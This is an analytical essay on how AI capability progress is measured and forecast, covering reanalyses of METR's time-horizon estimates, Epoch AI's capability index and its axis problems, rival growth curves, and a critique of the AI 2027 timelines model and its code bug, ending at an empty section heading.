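On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis whose estimates of the horizons and the doubling time accounted for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. METR's standard method treats each task's length as exact. The reanalysis allowed for the small number of attempts per task, for failed attempts, and for rough estimates where nobody had succeeded. AI wrote nearly all of the code, which is public.

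Adding the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals for individual horizons 14% wider. Witkin was right that METR had left this uncertainty out, but the intervals were already so wide that including it made much less difference than he expected. If errors in the human times are independent of the choice of tasks, a 14% increase means they contribute about half as much uncertainty as the choice of tasks does.

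Failed attempts had a larger effect. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after six. METR's method takes the geometric mean of only the two successes, which is about 2.4 hours. But the third person would have needed more than six hours. Counting that attempt as exactly six raises the mean to 3.3 hours, and the true figure would be higher. Statisticians handle such cases with *survival analysis*, which treats the length of an unfinished attempt as a minimum time.

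Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, equivalent to 47–73 days of progress. Most of the adjustments METR examined moved horizons in the opposite direction. METR had left failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. If someone quits after an hour because the work is outside their field, the attempt is weak evidence of how long a suitable person would need. The 28–47% increase is therefore probably too high, but ignoring every failure likely makes the tasks look too short.

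A systematic error could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, for example if the contractors were all slower than the people the chart should represent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which keeps it between about 118 and 144 days for the trend since 2023.

The reanalysis could not test whether stronger contractors had taken on the harder tasks. If this made the estimated lengths of the longest tasks half what they should be, while those of the shortest tasks were correct, the doubling time since 2023 would be 116 days. Witkin's concern about non-specialists implies an error in the opposite direction. METR reports that its contractors for software tasks had more experience than those for machine learning or cybersecurity tasks, but it is unclear whether contractors also differed by task length. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to answer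 this.

### Which findings concern level and which concern slope

Most problems with the human baselines, such as the slow contractors, the choice of average and the omission of failed attempts, are level errors, provided that they affect short and long tasks equally. Together they leave the absolute horizons uncertain by at least a factor of two, and by much more for comparisons with experienced employees. They are a good reason not to equate "a 12-hour horizon" with a day and a half of an engineer's work, but they give little reason to doubt that horizons have been growing exponentially.

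METR's adjustments for Opus 4.6 fall between the two kinds of error because they lower the newest points and barely change older ones. If the overstatement had grown steadily from zero for GPT-4 to the 36% suggested by SIMEX for Opus 4.6, the doubling time since 2023 would be about 143 days instead of 131. METR found that the noise only began to matter with Opus 4.5, so its actual effect on this trend is probably smaller. The noise could distort a trend over the last six months or year much more, because the affected models make up most of its data.

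Errors that grow with task length are the main threat to the slope. ErnestScribbler's result of under 10% does not cover them, because nobody outside METR has the information to measure them. Witkin's conclusion that the chart should not change anyone's view is too strong, since an error would have to be large and closely tied to task length to remove most of the growth. But his argument about specialists remains a real objection to the recent doubling time.

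Redefining the horizon can change the slope more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaced the 50% threshold with the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. People also fail more often on long tasks, so the required success rate falls as tasks get longer. On this definition the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The 1.9-month figure depends heavily on the human failures, which METR had given little weight because its contractors had little incentive to finish long tasks. If many gave up on tasks they could have completed, the measured human success rate on long tasks is too low, and models appear to overtake people too soon.

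## Whether the axis and the data support the curve

Every slope depends on what a step on the vertical axis represents, so redefining the horizon can change its doubling time. Anyone who compares the pace of progress in two periods assumes that a step near the bottom of the chart represents as much improvement as a step near the top.

An axis with equal steps is an *interval scale*. Celsius is one, since the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the rise from 20 to 30. A *ratio scale*, such as length or money, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. An *ordinal scale*, such as finishing positions in a race, gives only an order. An ordinal measure of AI ability can show which of two models is better and when a model first passed a milestone, but not whether progress has sped up.

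### The same models on two axes

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, and a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. On this scale, the best models have improved along nearly straight lines. METR's time horizon, plotted in hours on an ordinary axis, stays close to zero for years and then rises steeply.

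The table compares three models on both measures, using ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Step | Time between releases | ECI gain | Doublings of 50% horizon | Hours added to horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 months | 23.8 points | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 weeks | 5.0 points | 1.3 | 7.1 |

Measured in hours, the advance during the ten weeks between the two Claude models was larger than the advance during the preceding 32 months. Measured in doublings, it was 21% as large, the same as on the ECI. The hours chart looks explosive only because its axis shows hours rather than doublings.

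These figures imply about 3.8 ECI points per doubling of the horizon, while Epoch AI estimated about five when it launched the index. The difference affects conversions between the two measures, such as those in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. At 14 ECI points a year, the horizon would double every 100 days if a doubling takes 3.8 points and every 130 days if it takes five.

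### The "Y-axis problem"

Critics call the lack of comparable steps the "Y-axis problem". Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the most detailed case that neither measure solves it.

The size of a step on the ECI depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to the scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Epoch AI shifts and stretches the curve for each benchmark but otherwise keeps the same shape. The scores don't require this shape. As Lewis points out, Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fit about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. If Epoch AI allowed each benchmark its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

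Another curve would probably change the gaps between neighbouring models more than the long-term trend, as Lewis accepts. The ECI also assumes that one number can describe a model, which is harder to defend when the comparison includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can reproduce both results.

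Lewis objects that exponential growth in time horizons may reflect how people work rather than how AI improves. Research on test-taking suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, and that a less able person takes longer by a constant factor. If so, a model whose ability rises by equal amounts each year will show an exponentially growing horizon. In METR's data, each additional 6% of the total score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

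The best reply is that human time, unlike an ECI point, has a meaning outside the test. Zero minutes is a real zero, four hours is twice two hours, and employers pay for labour by the hour. So the claim that models can complete tasks twice as long as last year's models could is true or false however "capability" is defined. One critic of benchmark charts exempts time horizons for this reason, and Lewis also accepts that time has these advantages.

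This reply supports claims about hours of work on tasks like METR's, but not the further claim that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable or useful. On any exponential, the latest doubling adds more hours than all the earlier doublings combined. If hours measured capability or usefulness, a new version of Claude that doubled the horizon would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI, and few people would say that.

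Calling progress "linear" on the ECI also needs care. Under the formula, a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{\text{new odds}}{\text{old odds}} = e^{\alpha_b\,\Delta C}$$

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A gain of five ECI points therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML. When the ECI rises in a straight line over time, these odds grow exponentially.

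### How human time relates to AI difficulty

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, using a formula that lets the relationship bend:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *α* is the ability of model *j*, *β* is a slope that all models share, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR assumes *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it take any smooth shape that never falls. In a second version of their statistical model, they also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

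The fitted *f* was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 2 to 30 minutes therefore takes only a small improvement in ability, although at a doubling time of 131 days this 15-fold rise is equivalent to 512 days of progress. The same multiple of time can represent different gains in ability in different parts of the range.

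A flexible curve can always fit its own data more closely than a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested it on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted the results on the fifth. Both versions of the curve did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, so the evidence comes from all 26 models together.

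Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's confidence intervals. The three curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so the flat region does not explain Claude Opus 4.6's long horizon.

One possible cause is that METR's testers spent time on instructions and submission in short tasks, which would make a task longer for a person without making it much harder for a model.

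Nguyen and Fithian also found that, after rescaling, the models' estimated abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from the flexible curve did. METR's straight-line fit uses a model's results on every task, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on the model's position. The chart may therefore be a good record of performance on the whole suite, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

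METR's tasks end at 30 hours, and *f* could bend again beyond that. If tasks of one to four weeks were about equally hard for AI, horizons would pass through that range quickly with little gain in ability. If difficulty rose steeply with task length there, horizons would grow more slowly. Extending METR's line to one month assumes that neither happens.

### A rival to exponential growth

Even on an axis that everyone accepts, different curves can fit the same points. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

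$$h(t) = \gamma\,\sigma\big(k(t-t_0)\big)$$

Long before the date *t*₀, this curve is almost exactly exponential. At *t*₀, its inflection point, it reaches half its maximum *γ*, and growth in hours per year starts to slow. METR had reported that fitting such a curve would place the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

Ge and colleagues supported the S-curve by reporting a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If their horizons are in minutes, as these numbers suggest, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. This comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A five-minute error is small for GPT-5, which has a horizon of more than two hours, but it is larger than GPT-4's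 horizon of four minutes. The S-curve also has one more parameter than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they measured the error of every fit on the same data they fitted it to.

The S-curve can be tested against later models, because it can at most double after its inflection point. METR's older data put o3 at 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 at 137 minutes that August. A straight line between them gives about 113 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, so the curve's maximum is roughly 3 hours 45 minutes.

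| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Compared with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1.3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 3.2 times |

Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the paper's dataset, and Opus 4.6 came out four days before the date on the paper, so the curve was out of date when it appeared. METR's lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 9 minutes, is also above the maximum.

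Ge and colleagues proposed a second, more complex model, in which an AI system's horizon is its base ability multiplied by the contribution of reasoning, and each factor follows its own S-curve. The fit put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

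This version did better but also appears to have failed. METR's long trend, extended from GPT-5, gives a horizon of about 6 hours 40 minutes in June 2026. The reasoning part can at most double after that, and the base part has little growth left, so the forecast levels off near 13 hours. By November, METR's update had put the best models at about a work week, or 40 hours. METR added new tasks for that update, but the forecast holds only if those tasks account for a threefold difference.

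The idea behind the second model is still useful. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing rapidly until the last curve levels off. On this view, the exponential trend consists of separate breakthroughs and ends when new ones stop arriving. Results from later AI models disproved the two fitted curves but not this view, because adding an S-curve with a later inflection point could fit the new data too.

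### Four growth paths and the 80% horizon

Another reanalysis from February 2026 tested this ambiguity more systematically, using item response theory to fit four growth paths to METR's newer data, which then ended with GPT-5.2. One path was METR's exponential, two grew faster than an exponential, and the fourth levelled off. All four predicted success rates with the same mean squared error, 0.067. Their forecasts were very different, though, and the path that levelled off almost never reached a one-month horizon.

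A METR researcher objected that some of these paths would not fit the earlier models, going back to GPT-2. The reanalysis then added those models, and the four paths still fit about equally well, although none closely matched the bend in the trend around 2024. The objection therefore doesn't undermine this part of the argument. METR's data show that horizons grew quickly, but choosing between the paths requires some other reason to expect growth to speed up or slow down.

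The reanalysis also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for AI, and by its estimate, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. An "80% horizon" could therefore mean either the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length.

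For example, a third of the tasks at a given length might be easy for a model, a third average and a third hard.

| Chance on an average task | Chance on an easy task | Chance on a hard task | Success rate over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 80% | 97% | 35% | 71% |

The easy and hard tasks cancel out at 50%, but at 80% the hard tasks lower the success rate much more than the easy ones raise it, so the model reaches 80% over all tasks only at a shorter length. METR had published an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis gave 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen tasks, and argued that the second figure is what matters to users.

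The METR researcher replied that METR's figure is already close to the second definition. METR fits its curve to results on all tasks, easy and hard, and this variation in difficulty flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. The reanalysis author accepted that METR's method does not measure success on average tasks.

A statistician who does some work with METR then reported that a similar model, also using the second definition, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models. The statistician thought the difference came from tasks for which METR had only estimated the human time. The reanalysis treated errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which made the tasks look more varied than they are and lowered the 80% horizon.

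The tenfold correction is therefore not convincing. But two careful analyses of METR's data differ by a factor of about 20, so the 80% horizon depends much more on modelling choices than readers would guess from METR's single figure. If the reanalysis were right about every model, forecast dates based on 80% horizons would move about 435 days later, assuming a doubling time of 131 days, and the slope would not change.

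### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Curves that fit past data equally well may differ in how well they predict data they were not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used this difference to test whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML.

Epoch AI compared eight curves. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third allowed one break at the date that best fit the data. The other five bent upwards, ranging from a slight acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

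For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the earliest models, predicted the results of later ones, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their predictions for the following six months. To keep a burst of releases from looking like faster progress, it also ran the test with daily values interpolated between record-setting models. It repeated the comparison with parts of the data removed to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

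Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best, with a one-time jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the test does not establish a precise growth rate.

According to a September update, the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year on the ECI, compared with 6 for earlier models. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the older one, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

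In this test, the curve with separate lines for reasoning models has an advantage even on held-out data, because Epoch AI knew about the arrival of those models when it proposed the curve. The test also could not support a slowdown of the kind Ge and colleagues proposed, because none of the eight curves gradually levels off.

WeirdML was the only one of the four measures whose results were best predicted by a single straight line. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training by trial and error works well. If this explanation is right, the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before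 reasoning models, so the analysis could also have missed a real change.

### Whether the axis caused the speed-up

A sudden change of pace is less sensitive to the choice of axis than a gradual one. If *x* is true ability and a chart shows some smooth function *g* of it, then

$$\text{slope on the chart} = g'(x)\times\frac{dx}{dt}$$

If the pace *dx*/*dt* suddenly doubles, the slope on the chart doubles too, whatever *g* is. But *g* alone can produce a gradual bend, so a break in 2024 is stronger evidence of a faster pace than a slowly steepening curve is, unless the axis also has a break at the same point.

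Lewis argues that the apparent speed-up in both the ECI and the time horizon could be an error caused by changes in the tasks they use. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Their slopes in the ECI are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. METR's suite also changes, from very short software tasks to the longer HCAST tasks, and models reached the longer tasks at around the same time. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, has no such change and showed no speed-up.

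Both explanations fit all four measures, and Lewis calls the evidence for this one far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, in which case the ECI's formula already corrects for it. Recalculating the ECI using only benchmarks that existed before each model would be a useful check, although the smaller dataset might be too noisy to show a break. Until someone does this, the agreement between the ECI and METR's chart is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures would be.

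### The Bayesian ECI and perfect scores

By November 2026, Epoch AI had switched to a Bayesian method for calculating the ECI. The new method uses the same S-curve to predict a model's score on each benchmark, but it produces a range of plausible ECI values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average of these values with a 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their ECI values are fixed to set the scale.

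The method has to specify how far real scores scatter around the predicted score *μ*. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The fit estimates *σ* separately for each benchmark. The standard deviation equals *σ* at a predicted score of 50% and a fifth of *σ* at 99%. A beta distribution cannot handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first clips such scores to 0.1% and 99.9%.

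On 17 November, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of clipping value affects the index. This follows from the formula. If a model scores 100% on a benchmark where *σ* is 0.1, clipping the score at 99.99% instead of 99.9% makes the data favour a predicted score of 99% over one of 90% about 145 times more strongly, although the model's answers are the same. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, those two predicted scores correspond to ECI values 11 points apart, or almost ten months of progress at 14 points a year.

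The effect on a model's published score should be much smaller, because that score also depends on the model's other results. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. But the problem is worst for the newest models, which have the most scores near 100%, so it can change the slope of the trend as well as individual points.

A perfect score should give little information about how far an AI system's ability exceeds the benchmark's range. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model based on FrontierMath's Tier 4. In that model, a score of 50% puts a system's ECI at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, while 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4.

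Clipping also ignores the number of questions. A model with a true success rate of 98% has a 36% chance of answering all of 50 questions correctly, but almost no chance of answering all of 1,000. Epoch AI's method treats both perfect scores as 99.9%. Nguyen and Fithian's second model uses the number of successes and failures, so it doesn't need clipping. Epoch AI could do the same for benchmarks that publish their question counts. For the others, it could publish the index with two or three clipping values to show how far the newest points move.

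## Errors in forecasting models: the AI 2027 case

Forecasters sometimes feed a capability chart into a larger model that calculates when AI will reach some milestone. The model's assumptions may not appear on any chart, and outsiders may have to read the code to find them. The best-documented case is the timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario published in April 2025. *AI 2027* described month by month how AI might become superhuman in 2027. In June 2025, a computational physicist published a long critique of the model after reading its roughly 300 lines of code.

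### What the model takes in and what it predicts

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*. The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of this AI system for every research engineer it employs, and each copy would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler of their two methods, *time-horizon extension*, starts from METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and projects its growth to the length needed for a superhuman coder. The model then adds time for making the system cheap and fast, and subtracts the lead companies' internal models have over public ones. It also assumes that progress speeds up as AI helps more with AI research. Each simulation draws most of its inputs at random from ranges the forecasters chose.

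| Input (80% interval in brackets) | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) |
| Doubling time at the start | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings keep the same length | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that doublings get shorter | 45% | 40% |
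| Chance that doublings get longer | 10% | 10% |
| Time to make the system cheap and fast | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of internal models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

Ten years here means 20,000 working hours. Lifland set the requirement that high because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and its human testers were not top experts.

The second method, *benchmarks and gaps*, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's machine-learning research tasks. It then adds the months needed to overcome further obstacles, such as large codebases and vague instructions. Lifland preferred this method. The forecasters also made an overall forecast that allowed for factors outside both models, such as geopolitics. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed estimates.

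| Median year for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

### A curve that reaches infinity

The physicist's main target was the *superexponential* trend, the case in which doublings get shorter. Many curves grow faster than an exponential. In this one, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is

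$$t = 4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{\,n-1}) = 45\,(1-0.9^n)\ \text{months}$$

However large *n* becomes, *t* stays below 45 months. Solving for the horizon gives

$$h(t) = h_0\left(1-\frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}$$

which reaches infinity at 45 months, around the start of 2029, whatever the starting horizon *h*₀ is. The simulations stop once they reach the required horizon, so they never use an infinite value. But they do use the steep stretch before it, where a huge change in the horizon takes little time.

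The next table shows how long the horizon takes to reach 167 hours, which METR counts as one working month, from three starting points. It leaves out the extra speed-up from AI research assistance.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Plain exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 15.3 | 69 months | 36 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45.2 | 203 months | 44.6 months |

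Starting from a time horizon of 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes adds about 27 months to the forecast if growth is exponential, but only 8 months if it is superexponential. A 60-fold error in METR's measurement would therefore have little effect on the simulations that use the superexponential curve.

The superexponential curve is just as insensitive to its end point. Lifland and Jurkovic disagree most about the required horizon, and Lifland's is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This puts their dates 28 months apart on a plain exponential (73 months against 45), but less than eight months apart on the superexponential (37 against 29).

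The full model is more sensitive to the starting horizon than this one curve is. When another reader reran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because about half of the simulations use the other trends.

Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, since the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. This is a sensible judgment, but the April code did not connect the two inputs, so users who changed one had to know to change the other.

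Early results cannot easily show which curve is right. After one year, the exponential gives a horizon of 1 hour 35 minutes and the superexponential gives 1 hour 55 minutes, a gap well within METR's measurement error. After three years, the exponential gives 64 hours and the superexponential gives about five work years.

### The arguments behind the inputs

The April model included no uncertainty range for the 10% reduction, although that figure determines when the curve reaches infinity. With a 15% reduction, the curve would reach infinity after 30 months instead of 45. The model also included no range for the starting horizon, despite the wide error bars on METR's chart.

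Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons to expect shorter doublings. METR had found faster growth since 2024, though from few models. They also thought people found it easier to move from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. The physicist doubted this because short tasks have far more tutorials and worked examples for an AI to learn from, but neither side had a measurement.

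The physicist also misstated the size of the assumed effect, describing the later step as 60% easier. There are about five doublings between a day and a month, and 0.9⁵ is 0.59, so the later step takes about 60% as long, which makes it about 40% easier.

Lifland and Jurkovic also mistakenly counted the shrinking delay between training and release as a sign of acceleration. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its initial training ended, while newer models took about one month. If two models came out 24 months apart, the older after a seven-month delay and the newer after one month, developers finished training them 30 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest.

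The initial doubling time of 4.5 months was a judgment too. METR had estimated seven months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. The physicist objected that a temporary burst could look like a new trend, and with an initial doubling time of seven months, the superexponential curve would take 70 months to reach infinity. However, the 4.5-month guess has held up well, as METR later estimated 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023.

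### Differences between the text, the code and the graph

The write-up of the benchmarks-and-gaps method fits an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicts that AI will match the best humans in 2026. The physicist could not find this calculation in the code. The code instead used dates the forecasters had typed in, with 80% intervals of September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

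The physicist first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding both intervals in the write-up. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, which preserves the April text, also includes both intervals. The forecasters had therefore disclosed their inputs, but a reader could easily have assumed that the intervals came from the fitted curve.

The fit also depended on a guessed ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic set it at about 2.0, above the 1.5 they expected from the best human, and wrote that changing it made little difference, but they had tried only values around 2.0. With a ceiling of 1.4, the fitted curve would never reach 1.5. In December 2025 they added "within this range" to the claim.

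The trend labels could also mislead. A simulation in the "exponential" group starts with a horizon that doubles at regular intervals, but the model then speeds up progress as AI assists research, so the resulting horizon grows faster than exponentially.

The most visible mismatch was a graph in the scenario that showed METR's data with a rising curve that neither forecasting method had produced. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, whereas the model used 10%. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Members of the project shared versions of it as the scenario's prediction and compared new AI models with it. Because the curve did not come from the forecasting model, a good match was not evidence for or against that model.

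### The speed-up bug

The physicist also ran the model backwards from 2025 to check whether it matched the past. The model implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. By Jurkovic's own estimate, AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in this part of the code. Let *m*₀ be the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic research today, *m*₁ the factor when a superhuman coder arrives, and *x* the share of the distance covered. They had intended the gain above 1 to grow exponentially, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole factor:

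$$m_{\text{intended}} = 1+(m_0-1)\left(\frac{m_1-1}{m_0-1}\right)^{x}, \qquad m_{\text{coded}} = m_0\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)^{x}$$

With their example values of 1.1 today and 8.5 at the end, the two formulas agree only at the start and the finish.

| Share of the distance covered | Intended speed-up | Speed-up in the code |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (in the past) | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| 0% (today) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
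| 25% | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

A factor below 1 in the past would mean that researchers once worked more slowly than they would have without AI. The physicist noticed this absurd result and blamed the choice of equation. The backward test therefore revealed a symptom of the bug six months before the correction.

The bug made the median forecast about nine months too early. It probably also explains part of the model's poor fit to past data, which the physicist also criticized. The speed-ups wrongly slowed the model's past progress and pulled the curve away from the early data. Without them, the superexponential curve gives a horizon of about one minute when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That is close to GPT-4's actual 80% horizon, if that horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon of four or five minutes.

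Even a good fit to past data would not have shown that the superexponential forecast was right. The physicist fitted the superexponential and another three-parameter curve to METR's 11 points. Both matched closely, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The December notes also correct a reasoning error that no code test could have caught. For the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Lifland had estimated that making a superhuman coder cheap and fast enough would take 6.9 months. The corrected calculation gave about nine months from one dataset and 22 from another.

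### The authors' reply

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, and they paid the physicist $500 under their bounty programme for errors. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model, apologised for it, and withdrew the argument about release delays. They accepted that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary, since it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon paper. They promised to explain that the "exponential" case speeds up and that the forecasters had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgment.

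They rejected the larger conclusion, maintaining that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility, with a chance above 10% even without the superexponential curve. They conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but found the physicist's alternative less plausible. They also defended the ceiling on RE-Bench. An unconstrained fit levelled off at about 0.5, and they saw no reason to give it weight because the benchmark's own reference solutions score 1.0. This was a good defence of the ceiling, but it did not explain why the write-up presented a fit that the simulation did not use.

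The forecasters had not examined the physicist's section on speed-ups closely and said the speed-ups seemed intuitively reasonable. That part contained the nine-month bug. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median, but Lifland later added that the resulting changes plausibly could.

The deepest disagreement was about what a forecast may include. The physicist wanted strong evidence or theory for each component, and preferred METR's simple exponential because there were so few data points. Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that it is also a mistake to leave out an important factor because nobody has measured it. They called their model the "least bad" one. Publishing it let others see where their estimates came from and build a better model.

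### Whether a flawed model is useful

One reader objected that a forecast doesn't become sound because its rivals are worse, and that forecasters who choose both the curve and its parameters by intuition might as well draw the line by hand. A defender answered that the forecasters used the model to check whether a fast scenario contradicted known trends, not to form their beliefs. The reader replied that a model with enough free parameters would let almost any scenario pass that check.

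Lifland agreed that the model's many free parameters were a reason to distrust it, but reported that building it had changed both his and Kokotajlo's forecasts. People can also measure how much each written assumption affects the forecast, which they can't do with a hand-drawn line. Lifland measured this in an update dated 7 May 2025, before the critique appeared, using suggestions from Peter Johnson.

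| Change to the model | Median, time-horizon extension | Median, benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns in research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Larger starting share for software | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
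| New forecast of research staff | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of computing power | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about the 10% reduction | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The whole update moved one median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the other from December 2028 to March 2030. The last row tests uncertainty about the 10% figure by adding a range on both sides of it. A different central value could move the median much further, so this row doesn't show that the figure is unimportant.

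This experiment strongly supports publishing flawed models, provided readers know which parts are based on judgment. Lifland had hesitated to add a prominent warning because he feared non-specialists would dismiss the forecast altogether. In December 2025, the project added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### The models that followed

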